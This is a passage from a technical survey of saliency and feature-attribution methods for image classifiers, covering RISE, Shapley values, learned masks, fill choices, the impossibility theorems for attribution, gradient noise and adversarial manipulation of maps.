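To make a mask, the program draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells and makes each cell visible with probability ½. It enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with smooth edges and crops a random 224 by 224 window. Then it multiplies the image by the mask, runs the model and adds the mask, weighted by the output, to a running total. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for a ResNet-50. They chose coarse masks because switching single pixels on and off can change the output erratically, and because there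 would be far too many possible single-pixel masks to sample well.

Because the mask has smooth edges, it dims many pixels without making them black. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, darkened 50 images evenly and found that 40 percent of the original brightness was enough for the model to rank the correct class first in 90 percent of cases. The model can therefore still use a pixel that a mask mostly hides.

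The maps can help explain a mistake. A ResNet-50 found a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, though the map cannot confirm this.

### Credit borrowed under random masks

Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 whenever the dog is visible and 0.1 otherwise. The dog's RISE score is 0.9. A patch of wall has no effect on the output, but half of the masks that show the wall also show the dog, so the wall scores 0.5. If the masks leave 90 percent of the image visible, the wall scores 0.82, almost as much as the dog.

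Sakowicz produced this effect, which the thesis calls saliency misattribution, with a picture of a dog and a cat. The dog was in the top cell of the mask, the cat was in the bottom right cell, and the bottom left cell contained nothing relevant. As the share of visible cells rose to 90 percent, the gap between the scores of the dog's cell and the irrelevant cell shrank. The cat's cell kept a low score for "dog" because showing the cat shifted probability from "dog" to "cat". Areas with no evidence for any class are therefore the most likely to receive credit that belongs to other areas.

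Using more masks reduces the part of the effect that is due to chance, such as when one patch of wall happens to appear with the dog more often than another. Sakowicz expects the effect to fade as the number of masks grows, but the wall's 0.5 remains because it is the exact average over all masks. One remedy is to subtract the average output over the masks that hide the region, which gives the wall 0 and the dog 0.8. When half of the cells are visible on average, this difference is the Banzhaf value, which Lin and colleagues list alongside RISE.

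The position of the cell edges can also make the map misleading. In a picture of several goldfish, Sakowicz drew a cell boundary through the highest-scoring fish. That fish's score fell because the masks seldom left all of it visible, and a different fish became the brightest in the map. RISE reduces this problem by shifting the grid at random.

Competition between classes also distorts the scores when masks hide little of the image. In one map for "bull mastiff", the dog's eyes and snout scored lowest, because they also raised the probabilities of "pug" and "Shih-Tzu". Sakowicz recommends leaving 20 to 50 percent of the image visible and suspects that measuring the logit instead of the probability would help.

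### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For an image, the players are pixels or regions and the payoff is the model's output. Imagine starting with everything hidden and revealing the regions one at a time in a random order. Each region changes the output when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

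φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of regions without *i*. Here *d* is the number of regions, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the regions in *S* are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. Occlusion measures only the case in which *i* comes last.

The Shapley value is the only score that has all four properties listed in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026). The scores satisfy completeness, interchangeable regions get equal scores, a region that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The table compares the methods on two invented models, each with three regions and an output of 1 or 0. Region C never affects the output.

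| | A and B each, if either is enough | C | A and B each, if both are needed | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RISE, half visible | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the output of 1 in both cases. But they are the same for both models, so a reader can't tell from them whether A and B must both be present to produce that output or either one is enough.

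Computing Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every possible set of visible regions, and *d* regions have 2^*d* sets. For the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, the number of sets has more than 15,000 digits. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) obtains exact values for a vision transformer by cutting each image into a 4 by 4 grid, which leaves 16 regions and 65,536 sets. With more regions, researchers estimate the values by sampling. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) uses 50,000 samples to estimate values for 247 regions in a picture of a brown bear.

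SHAP is the usual name for methods that explain predictions with Shapley values. One version, KernelSHAP, samples sets of regions to leave visible and fits a simple model in which each visible region adds a fixed amount to the output. If each set is weighted correctly, these amounts estimate the Shapley values. LIME, covered in a later section, also fits a simple model to masked images.

Averaging over all orders can hide what a region does in the actual image. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) put a red marker on every dog picture in a dataset, some of the cat pictures and none of the bird pictures. The marker could then lower the "cat" logit for a complete cat picture, even if the classifier still chose "cat". The marker's average effect fell almost linearly as more of the rest of the image became visible.

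Suppose the marker adds 3 to the logit when no other regions are visible, 2 when one is, 0 when two are, and −1 when all three are. The Shapley value weights these four cases equally, so the marker scores +1. But hiding it in the complete image would raise the logit by 1.

Nagarajan and colleagues compare Shapley values with the least core, another way to divide a payoff. In the least core, the scores must add up to the full output, and each group of regions must receive at least what it produces alone, minus a shortfall that the method makes as small as possible. In the example, the regions other than the marker produce 1 more alone than the whole image does, so the marker's score can be at most −1 plus the shortfall. In their experiments, distracting features like the marker often had higher Shapley values than least-core scores. This does not make the Shapley values wrong, because a feature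 can support a class in a partial view and count against it in the full image. But a positive Shapley value does not establish that the region helped in the full image.

### Necessary and sufficient parts

A part of the image is necessary if hiding only that part lowers the output, and sufficient if the model still gives the output when everything else is hidden. If an image shows two dogs and either is enough for the output "dog", each dog is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the model needs both an eye and an ear, both are necessary, and showing just one is not sufficient. Occlusion tests necessity, while RISE and Shapley values mix necessity and sufficiency in a single score.

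Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, call a set of pixels sufficient if the model's top class stays the same when a fixed value replaces all other pixels, and no smaller set within it has this property. They call a set necessary if hiding it changes the top class.

Keeping the top class is a weak requirement because the probability of that class can still fall sharply. A ResNet-50 gave "washbasin" a probability of 0.6 for one photograph, but only 0.04 for a sufficient set of pixels from it. A larger set that was both sufficient and necessary raised the probability to 0.757, higher than for the whole image. The model classified the remaining pixels as "toilet seat" when that set was hidden.

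A sufficient set of pixels may stop being sufficient when more of the image is restored. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that a ResNet-50 classified as "ladybug", the same label it gave the full photograph. Adding no more than 20 pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. Sufficiency in their basic definition therefore applies to one set of pixels on one background, and is little evidence of how the model will classify partly restored images.

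An image can also have several sufficient sets. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) searches for as many as it can find, each a minimal group of superpixels that keeps at least 90 percent of the original score when the rest of the image is blurred. A map that shows only one of these groups leaves out others that are also sufficient.

### Learned masks

A program can also search for a mask directly by gradient descent. SEAMS, which Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) introduced in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, looks for a small part of the image that preserves a chosen output, which may be a class probability or an internal representation of the image. Unlike occlusion and RISE, SEAMS needs gradients from the model.

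The program first runs the original image and stores the output *y*. It then gives every pixel a positive number *u* and computes the mask as

*M* = α × *u* / mean(*u*), with values above 1 cut to 1

The budget α limits how much of the image can stay visible. Because the values average α before the cut, raising one pixel's share lowers the share of the others. The program keeps the pixels that *M* selects and fills the rest with a mixture of a heavily blurred copy and a distorted copy of the same image. It applies random changes to the result, such as cropping and rotation, and runs the model again. The loss to minimize is

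(new output − *y*)² + 2α

averaged over several random versions. The first term keeps the output the same, and the second shrinks the mask. The program adjusts *u* and α to lower the loss and repeats this 2,000 times, which takes about 40 seconds per image on one graphics card. In a comparison that used 500 steps on different hardware, SEAMS took 49 seconds and integrated gradients about one.

A vision transformer gave an image of an ice-cream sundae a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The SEAMS mask for ice cream kept part of the white scoop, while the mask for chocolate sauce kept the brown drizzle. Each mask could keep less than 2 percent of the image.

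A dark pixel in such a mask may still be relevant. Given a basket of strawberries, SEAMS may keep one and drop the others, because one is enough. The choice also varies between runs. For class probabilities, Trędowicz and colleagues measured overlap as the area two masks share divided by the area they cover together. Masks from repeated runs on the same model overlapped by about 0.6, while masks from a vision transformer and a convolutional network overlapped by only 0.13. The researchers conclude that the two models rely on different evidence. But if an image contains several sets of pixels that are each sufficient, the models might also share evidence that neither mask shows.

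### What fills the hole

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so any method that hides part of an image must fill that part with other values. The score measures the effect of replacing the original content with this fill. A black fill therefore causes the same baseline blindness as a black baseline in integrated gradients.

Filling the removed area with a plain colour can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that a ResNet-50 assigns high class probabilities to some standard fillings even on their own. Blurring avoids sharp edges but leaves colours and rough shapes, from which a good classifier can often recognise what was removed.

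Trędowicz and colleagues tested the same SEAMS masks with two fillings for the removed pixels. The table gives the probability of the class when only the selected pixels stay sharp.

| Image | Grey filling | Blurred filling |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Carousel | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average of ten images | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The pixels selected for the spaniel are enough for the model to predict "spaniel" when the rest of the image is blurred, but not when it is grey, so part of the evidence came from the blur. Trędowicz and colleagues accept this and describe the selected region as sufficient together with what fills the rest of the image.

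No filling for the removed pixels is neutral for every image. Even the average colour of a dataset creates a flat patch that real photographs rarely contain. For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compares the mean of the image, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and the average of healthy training images. The effect of removing the same pixels varied with the filling. The output could also drop because the altered image looks unusual rather than because the pixels are missing.

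Covert and colleagues argue for averaging the model's output over fillings that are likely given the visible part of the image, and show that only this choice agrees with the standard rules of probability. Lin and colleagues prove that this method also gives the same scores to two models that agree on all realistic images, whereas a black filling can make their scores differ because it tests them on unrealistic images. But nobody knows the true distribution of fillings, so a program has to estimate it.

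Generative models can fill the removed region with plausible content, a technique called inpainting. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes earlier medical work that replaced lesions with realistic healthy tissue. However, the generator may restore what was removed. *Back to the Baseline* gives an example in which one attribution method selected random pixels for removal and another selected a structured set. A diffusion model rebuilt an image with the same content in both cases, and the two methods got identical results in a deletion test. If a generator redraws a hidden ear from the rest of the dog, the classifier's output barely changes and the ear scores near zero, even if the classifier relied on it. The score then measures what the ear adds to the information in the rest of the picture, whereas a grey filling measures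 the effect of replacing the ear with a grey patch.

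## Whether the score of a single pixel has a meaning of its own

Most of the methods in the last two sections can give a single pixel an exactly defined score, but that score may still be a poor description of what the model does. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) doubt that individual pixels should be the main unit of attribution. Other researchers have since proved that some widely used scores can be unreliable for a different reason, even for answering simple questions about a pixel.

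### The argument against pixels as units

Olah and colleagues argue that a pixel's meaning is entangled with that of other pixels, is not robust to simple changes, such as in brightness or contrast, and is far removed from high-level concepts like the output class. They prefer to ask whether something the network detected at a position, such as a floppy ear, mattered for the class "labrador retriever".

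A mid-grey pixel can belong to a dog's nose, a road or a cloud, and only the surrounding pixels show which. How much this affects a pixel's score depends on the model. In a linear model, a pixel's contribution is its weight times its value, whatever the other pixels are. In a deep network, changing one pixel can switch ReLUs on or off and so change the gradients of other pixels. A score of +0.02 then holds only while every other pixel in the photograph stays the same, and a pixel of the same colour in another photograph might score −0.02. The score can still be correct for the original photograph. Larger units have the same problem to a lesser degree, since a patch of fur can belong to a dog or to a coat.

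Brightening an image can change its pixels' integrated gradients scores even when the model's output stays the same. Suppose a model measures the difference across an edge, *f* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, and the two pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.7. The output is 0.5. If someone brightens the whole image by 0.2, the pixels become 0.4 and 0.9 and the output is still 0.5. The gradients are −1 and +1 in both images. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives −0.2 and 0.7 before the change and −0.4 and 0.9 after it. The scores still add up to 0.5, but both have changed. The objection therefore applies to contributions measured from a fixed baseline, but not to this model's gradients. Brightening the baseline by the same amount would restore the original scores.

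The distance between pixels and concepts matters because a deep network has many nonlinear steps between them. Olah and colleagues consider attribution between adjacent layers reliable, since the mapping between them is close to linear. Over longer distances, the result can depend on the path, such as the route integrated gradients takes from the baseline to the image. In their experience, attribution to high-level features is much more consistent than attribution to the input, though they give no measurements. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) argue in *The FIX Benchmark* that scores are only as interpretable as the features they belong to, and that single pixels are often too small to have a clear meaning in relation to the whole image.

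Whether this distance is a problem depends on the question. Mucsányi and colleagues give examples of questions that pixel scores cannot answer, such as whether "glass" or "paper" mattered more to a prediction, and whether the same is true of other images of that class. But someone who wants to know whether a watermark in the corner of an X-ray affects the diagnosis is asking about particular pixels. The argument gives good reason to use larger units for questions about object parts such as ears and wheels, but it does not show that a pixel's score is wrong.

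### Single pixels that matter

One reply is that pixel scores are mathematically well defined. Lin and colleagues write many removal-based scores as weighted sums of the model's outputs when different sets of features are visible. For a given method, model, image and fill colour, such a sum has one correct value, whether the features are pixels or regions. The score is therefore not arbitrary, but it may not be what the reader wants to know.

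A single pixel can also decide a prediction. In a one-pixel attack, a program searches for a pixel and a new colour for it that change a classifier's answer while all other pixels stay the same. Su, Vargas and Sakurai showed in 2017 that such attacks work on many photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and on a smaller share of larger ones.

A successful attack does not show that the pixel's score was informative, though. The attack tries many colours, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and occlusion tests a single replacement. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.3 and the model's answer changes only when the value exceeds 0.9. The gradient is 0 and turning the pixel black has no effect, so both methods give it a score of zero, but brightening it to 1 would change the answer. The attack's success also depends on the other pixels, so the same change may have no effect in another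 photograph.

A more modest reply is that pixel scores have meaning only when added up. If the logit is 10 higher on the image than on the baseline, and 50,176 pixels share the difference, the average score is about 0.0002. One score that small is hard to interpret, but the sum of a few hundred on a dog's ear might be informative. Completeness, too, concerns the sum of the scores. In a linear model, the scores in any region add up to exactly how much the output would fall if the baseline replaced that region, but interactions between pixels can break this equality in other models.

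### Two models with the same map

As the previous section showed, Shapley values can be the same whether a model needs two regions together or either one is enough. Integrated gradients has the same problem, and two pixels are enough to show why. Let both be white, with the value 1, and let the baseline be black. In one model the output needs both pixels:

*f* = *x*₁*x*₂

In the other, either pixel is enough:

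*f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂

Both models output 1 on the image and 0 on the baseline.

| | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each pixel | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of output when one pixel turns black | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, each pixel | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value, each pixel | ½ | ½ |

The gradient with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂ in the first model and 1 − *x*₂ in the second, so at the image it is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Integrated gradients averages this gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient rises from 0 to 1 in the first model and falls from 1 to 0 in the second, so the average is ½ in both. For the Shapley values, the pixel added second gets all the credit when both pixels are needed, and the pixel added first gets it all when either is enough. Each pixel comes first in half of the orders, so its score is again ½ in both models.

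Any method that satisfies completeness and treats interchangeable pixels alike must give each pixel a score of 1/2 in both models. The two pixels are interchangeable in each model, so their scores must be equal, and completeness requires them to add up to 1. But blackening one pixel removes the whole output in the first model and none of it in the second.

Gradients and single removals separate these two models but confuse others. The model *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ also has a gradient of 1 for each pixel and loses 1 when either turns black, exactly like the model that needs both, although here each pixel works independently of the other. A score for the pair can tell all three models apart:

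*f*(1, 1) − *f*(1, 0) − *f*(0, 1) + *f*(0, 0)

This measures the interaction. It is +1 when both pixels are needed, −1 when either suffices, and 0 when they simply add.

In both of the original models, the two scores of ½ add up to a correct score for the pair, because the output drops by 1 when both pixels turn black. The sum is no longer correct if the pair interacts with a pixel outside it. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ with three white pixels, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each pixel ⅓, so the first two pixels together score ⅔, but blackening them removes the whole output of 1. A later section covers a bound on the error from explaining a model one feature at a time.

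### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from a pixel's score about the model's behaviour near the image, such as whether brightening the pixel would raise the output or whether changing it would have any effect. The paper proves that, for a large family of methods, using the scores to answer such questions can be no better than random guessing.

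The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness is the property described earlier, but here it must hold for every baseline, including a whole distribution of images with its average output. Linear is a condition on models without interactions, where the output is a sum of separate functions of each pixel:

*f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*_d(*x*_d)

For such a model, a linear method gives pixel *j* the score it would get if *f*ⱼ were the entire model. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

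Together the conditions leave no freedom when there are no interactions. With a black baseline, the score must be

φⱼ = *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − *f*ⱼ(0)

This compares the function's output at the pixel's actual value with its output at black, and doesn't depend on the outputs in between. The table gives four invented one-pixel models. The pixel's value is 0.5, and all four models output 0.5 on the image.

| Model | Output on black | Score | Effect of slightly brightening the pixel |
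|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | +0.5 | Output rises |
| 1.5*x* up to *x* = 0.4, then 1 − *x* | 0 | +0.5 | Output falls |
| 1.25*x* up to *x* = 0.4, then 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | No change |
| 0.5 − 0.25*x* up to *x* = 0.4, then *x* | 0.5 | 0 | Output rises |

A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the pixel's value raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the model is insensitive to the pixel. People do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a rule for admitting patients to a cancer trial had no effect on the trial's measured result.

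The general proof works like the table. For any behaviour of the model within a distance δ of the pixel's value, and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. They keep the chosen behaviour within that distance and adjust the slope beyond it until the output on the baseline gives the chosen score.

They phrase the consequence in terms of a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that brightening the pixel raises the output, and the alternative that it lowers it. A test is any rule that takes the scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true, each measured on the model where the test does worst. The theorem is

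specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that ignores the scores and flips a coin is right half the time under either hypothesis. No rule based on the scores can do better under both, because two models can have the same scores even though the first satisfies the null hypothesis and the second satisfies the alternative. The rule then rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability for both models. If that probability is 0.7, the rule is right 30 percent of the time on the first and 70 percent of the time on the second. The two figures always add up to 100 percent, so they can't both exceed 50 percent.

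The theorem assumes that the pixel can take a continuous range of values around its actual one, that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the constructed ones. A black pixel with a black baseline violates the baseline condition, but its score is no more useful because of baseline blindness. The constructed models need only a few linear pieces outside the neighbourhood, and ReLU networks of moderate size can reproduce them exactly.

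In Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples, the score fails because it depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline, while the user is asking about its behaviour near the image. The counterexamples contain no interactions, so the entanglement of pixels is not the cause. Larger units do not automatically fix this, since Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to questions about changing several features at once. The theorem does not cover a region that can only be fully visible or fully hidden, because such a region has no nearby values. In a model where regions do not interact, the score of such a region is exactly the effect of hiding it.

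### From the worst case to trained networks

One objection is that the theorem concerns the worst model in a large class, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with a calculation and an experiment.

The calculation uses the one-input models *f* = *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *a* is a random number from the standard normal distribution. With *n* = 2, an input of 1, and a baseline distribution in which *x* averages 0 and *x*² averages 0.75, the score is 0.25*a* − 1 and the slope at the input is 2*a* − 1. When *a* is between 0.5 and 4, the slope is positive but the score is negative. A user who relied on the sign of the score to infer the sign of the slope would therefore be wrong for about 31 percent of these models, even though they are much simpler than a neural network.

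The researchers trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with average accuracies of 99, 90 and 80 percent. They trained ten networks per dataset, took 20 test images for each network and examined a sample of 10 pixels. They checked whether a pixel's score could predict whether brightening the pixel gave a higher average output than darkening it, and whether changing the pixel made the output vary unusually strongly. To find the right answers, they varied each pixel's value up and down by as much as 10 percent of its range and recorded the output at 20 points. They tried 40 cut-offs for the score, so that an unlucky choice could not explain a failure.

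On the image datasets, every method they tested (SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME) was close to random guessing. Changing the range from 10 percent to anything between 1 and 50 percent gave similar results. They ran the same comparison on five datasets of tabular data, such as credit applications and measurements of wine. On these, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in most cases, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. The choice of baseline affected the results for integrated gradients, but nobody could have known in advance which baseline to use without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

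The theorem fits the results for images but cannot explain all of them, because it does not cover the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks for tabular data are simpler, so a gradient describes them over a wider range. The SHAP result is weaker evidence about single pixels than it seems. Exact values took too much computation for images, so the program estimated the scores by hiding groups of pixels. Since the researchers treated each pixel as a feature, the experiment did not test whether scores for whole regions would have done better.

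### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model. A user who wants to know whether a pixel affects the output can vary its value and watch the output. If the pixel has no effect, the output never changes, so the test produces no false positives and its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity depends on how many values the user tries.

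To guarantee that the test finds an effect, the researchers need a limit on how steeply the output can change. Call the limit *L*, so that moving a pixel by some amount changes the output by at most *L* times that amount. An output that shifts by ε somewhere in the range must then also shift noticeably at neighbouring values, and random samples will eventually land there. For one pixel, a range of width δ and *n* samples, they state a sensitivity of

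1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bracketed term is 0.6, and five samples give a sensitivity of 92 percent. The same limit on steepness does not help complete and linear scores, because the impossibility proof also works for models that obey the limit.

When pixels have to change together, the number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs for a watermark of ten pixels. Testing a single pixel takes far fewer, but at five runs each, testing all 50,176 pixels separately takes about 250,000. It would also miss a watermark if any part of it is enough on its own, for the same reason that single removals give zero in the "either suffices" model. The approach is therefore better suited to testing a specific suspicion about a small part of the image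 than to drawing a complete map.

Bilodeau and colleagues point to methods in between, including RISE and several kinds of learned mask, which had outperformed SHAP and integrated gradients on many tasks in earlier experiments. These methods also query the model on altered images, but nobody had proved when they are reliable.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to a pixel, the gradient can perfectly separate models that are sensitive to the pixel from models that are not, while complete and linear methods can still fail at this task. However, how small the change must be depends on the model and cannot be determined from the gradient. If the model is linear, every method they consider recovers its behaviour exactly. The theorem does cover the common version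 of SHAP, which fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones. They expect a similar result for the version that takes the visible features into account, but have not proved it.

Restricting the class of models can also make scores useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction had left open. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because a differentiable function can have any gradient at the image and still take any values at the other sampled points. Limiting the size of the gradient does not make it informative, but limiting both its size and how fast it can change does. Similarly, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited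 depth but informative for trees whose depth is capped.

Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions can be reliable only if the model is fairly simple or the explanation comes with further information, such as a guarantee that the gradient is stable around the input. They accept that uninformative explanations may do little harm in debugging, where a misleading clue wastes some time, but consider them a problem in legal or safety-critical uses. Their theorems are about tabular data, and they leave images to future work. They do note that image networks trained to resist small changes to the input tend to have gradients that people find easier to interpret, which fits their results.

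Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, would rather give up completeness. They consider methods that are complete, give zero to features that never affect the output, and score a sum of models by adding the models' scores. For smooth models, every such method equals the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a correction that depends on how strongly the model curves. In the two-pixel example, the gradient part is 1 per pixel when both pixels are needed and 0 when either suffices. The corrections are −½ and +½ respectively, so each pixel scores ½ in both models and the scores can't tell the models apart.

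Their alternative defines scores for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then builds the scores of other models from those. In their two-input example, the score of *x*₁ is the average output over all values of *x*₂ while *x*₁ keeps its actual value. Each pixel then scores ½ when both are needed and 1 when either suffices, so the map now differs between the models. However, the scores in the second model add up to 2 although the output is 1. The new scores do not show local behaviour either. The same construction would give 0.5 for all four one-pixel models in the earlier table, because each model outputs 0.5 on the image.

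Others question whether any set of axioms could settle the matter. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that papers often list intuitive requirements and conclude that only their own method meets them all, but that the lists differ between papers. They regard none of the axioms as absolutely necessary. Completeness makes sense for someone who wants to divide up a total, but not for predicting what would happen if a pixel changed.

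The theorem is about what attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity fail to reveal. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarizes it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but integrated gradients and SHAP have both. The paper proves separately that if a method ranks all the features in a strongly correlated group by importance, and the ranking is faithful to each model, the ranking cannot stay the same when the model is retrained. For two interchangeable features, either order is equally likely, depending on the random seed used in training.

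Caraker and colleagues study overall importance across a dataset, mostly in tabular data. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are also strongly correlated, so which of two adjacent pixels looks brighter on a map may be arbitrary. They suggest averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models, which gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores. However, the average describes the group of models and may not match the scores from the model that made the prediction.

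## How stable a map is under small changes

A bright spot on a saliency map may disappear after a change that seems irrelevant, such as adding faint noise to the image, retraining the same network from different random weights, or encoding the image differently. For example, a programmer can subtract 1 from every pixel value and adjust the first layer to cancel the subtraction, so that each photograph gets the same output as before. A method can be stable under one of these changes but not another. The plain gradient stays the same under this new encoding but often changes sharply under faint noise.

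### Why gradient maps look noisy

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant until a ReLU switches on or off, at which point it can jump. A deep network has so many ReLUs that an invisible change to the image can switch some of them. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the gradients for one pixel's red, green and blue values while gradually adding noise too faint to see. The gradients changed considerably, even though the network classified the image correctly at every step.

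Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how depth makes gradients less stable. Their simplest networks took a single number as input and had 200 ReLUs per layer. Nearby inputs had similar gradients when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. A gradient is a sum over the paths through the network on which every ReLU is on. For two typical inputs, a ReLU that is on for one is on for the other half the time, so after *L* layers the inputs share only 1/2^*L* of their paths. The correlation between their gradients is also 1/2^*L*, or about 0.001 for ten layers. In residual networks such as ResNet-50, which have connections that skip layers, the correlation falls only about as fast as 1/√*L* when a common form of normalization is used. These results are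 for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training.

They also compare different inputs, not neighbouring pixels in one image. Neighbouring pixels can get very different gradients because they enter the network through different weights, and ordinary training doesn't force those gradients to be similar. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) proposes another cause of noise, that features irrelevant to the class pass through the ReLUs and leave traces in the map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

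Some of the noise forms a regular grid. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces this grid to the stride, the number of pixels a filter moves at a time. If a filter 3 pixels wide has a stride of 2, every second pixel lies in two windows and the others in one. In two dimensions, some pixels lie in four windows and others in only one. The backward pass adds up the gradients from all the windows, so a pixel can get several times its neighbour's gradient just because of its position.

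Max-pooling adds a less regular pattern. It shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest activation in each small block, and the backward pass sends the block's whole gradient to that one position. Average-pooling spreads the gradient evenly across the block. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the fine detail in the gradient at each layer of a ResNet-50. It jumped at each max-pooling step, even in an untrained network, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced it. At least part of the pattern therefore comes from the architecture, not from training. Filtering out the fine detail made less difference for a vision transformer, where the noise may have another cause.

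### Changing the map but not the prediction

A model with two input pixels shows how a map can change while the output stays the same. Let *f* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂), and suppose a tiny change moves the pixel values from (0.50, 0.51) to (0.51, 0.50). Each cell below gives the scores of the first and second pixel, with black as the baseline.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
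| Integrated gradients | 0 and 0.51 | 0.51 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.26 and 0.25 |

The gradient and integrated gradients move all the credit from one pixel to the other, while the Shapley values hardly change.

The best-known demonstrations on real networks date from 2017 to 2019 and use older convolutional networks. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet classified correctly. They altered each photograph in up to 300 small steps to change its saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. No pixel value could change by more than a fixed limit, such as 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In one case, the highlight moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. The attack worked on the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, though it affected integrated gradients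 least.

Random changes also affected which pixels scored highest. When the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30 percent on average. The overall shape of the maps and the rough location of the highlight changed much less.

Deliberate changes alter a map more than random changes of the same size because their effects add up across pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a model that applies one curved function to a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose it has 150,528 inputs with weights of equal size, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by about 388ε. Random moves of the same size typically shift it by only about ε. In this simple model, a change that alters the map also alters the prediction, but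 in deeper networks the direction that most affects the map can be at right angles to the one that most affects the output.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose what the new map should look like. Their program changed an image *x* into a similar image *x*\* by minimizing

‖map(*x*\*) − target‖² + γ‖output(*x*\*) − output(*x*)‖²

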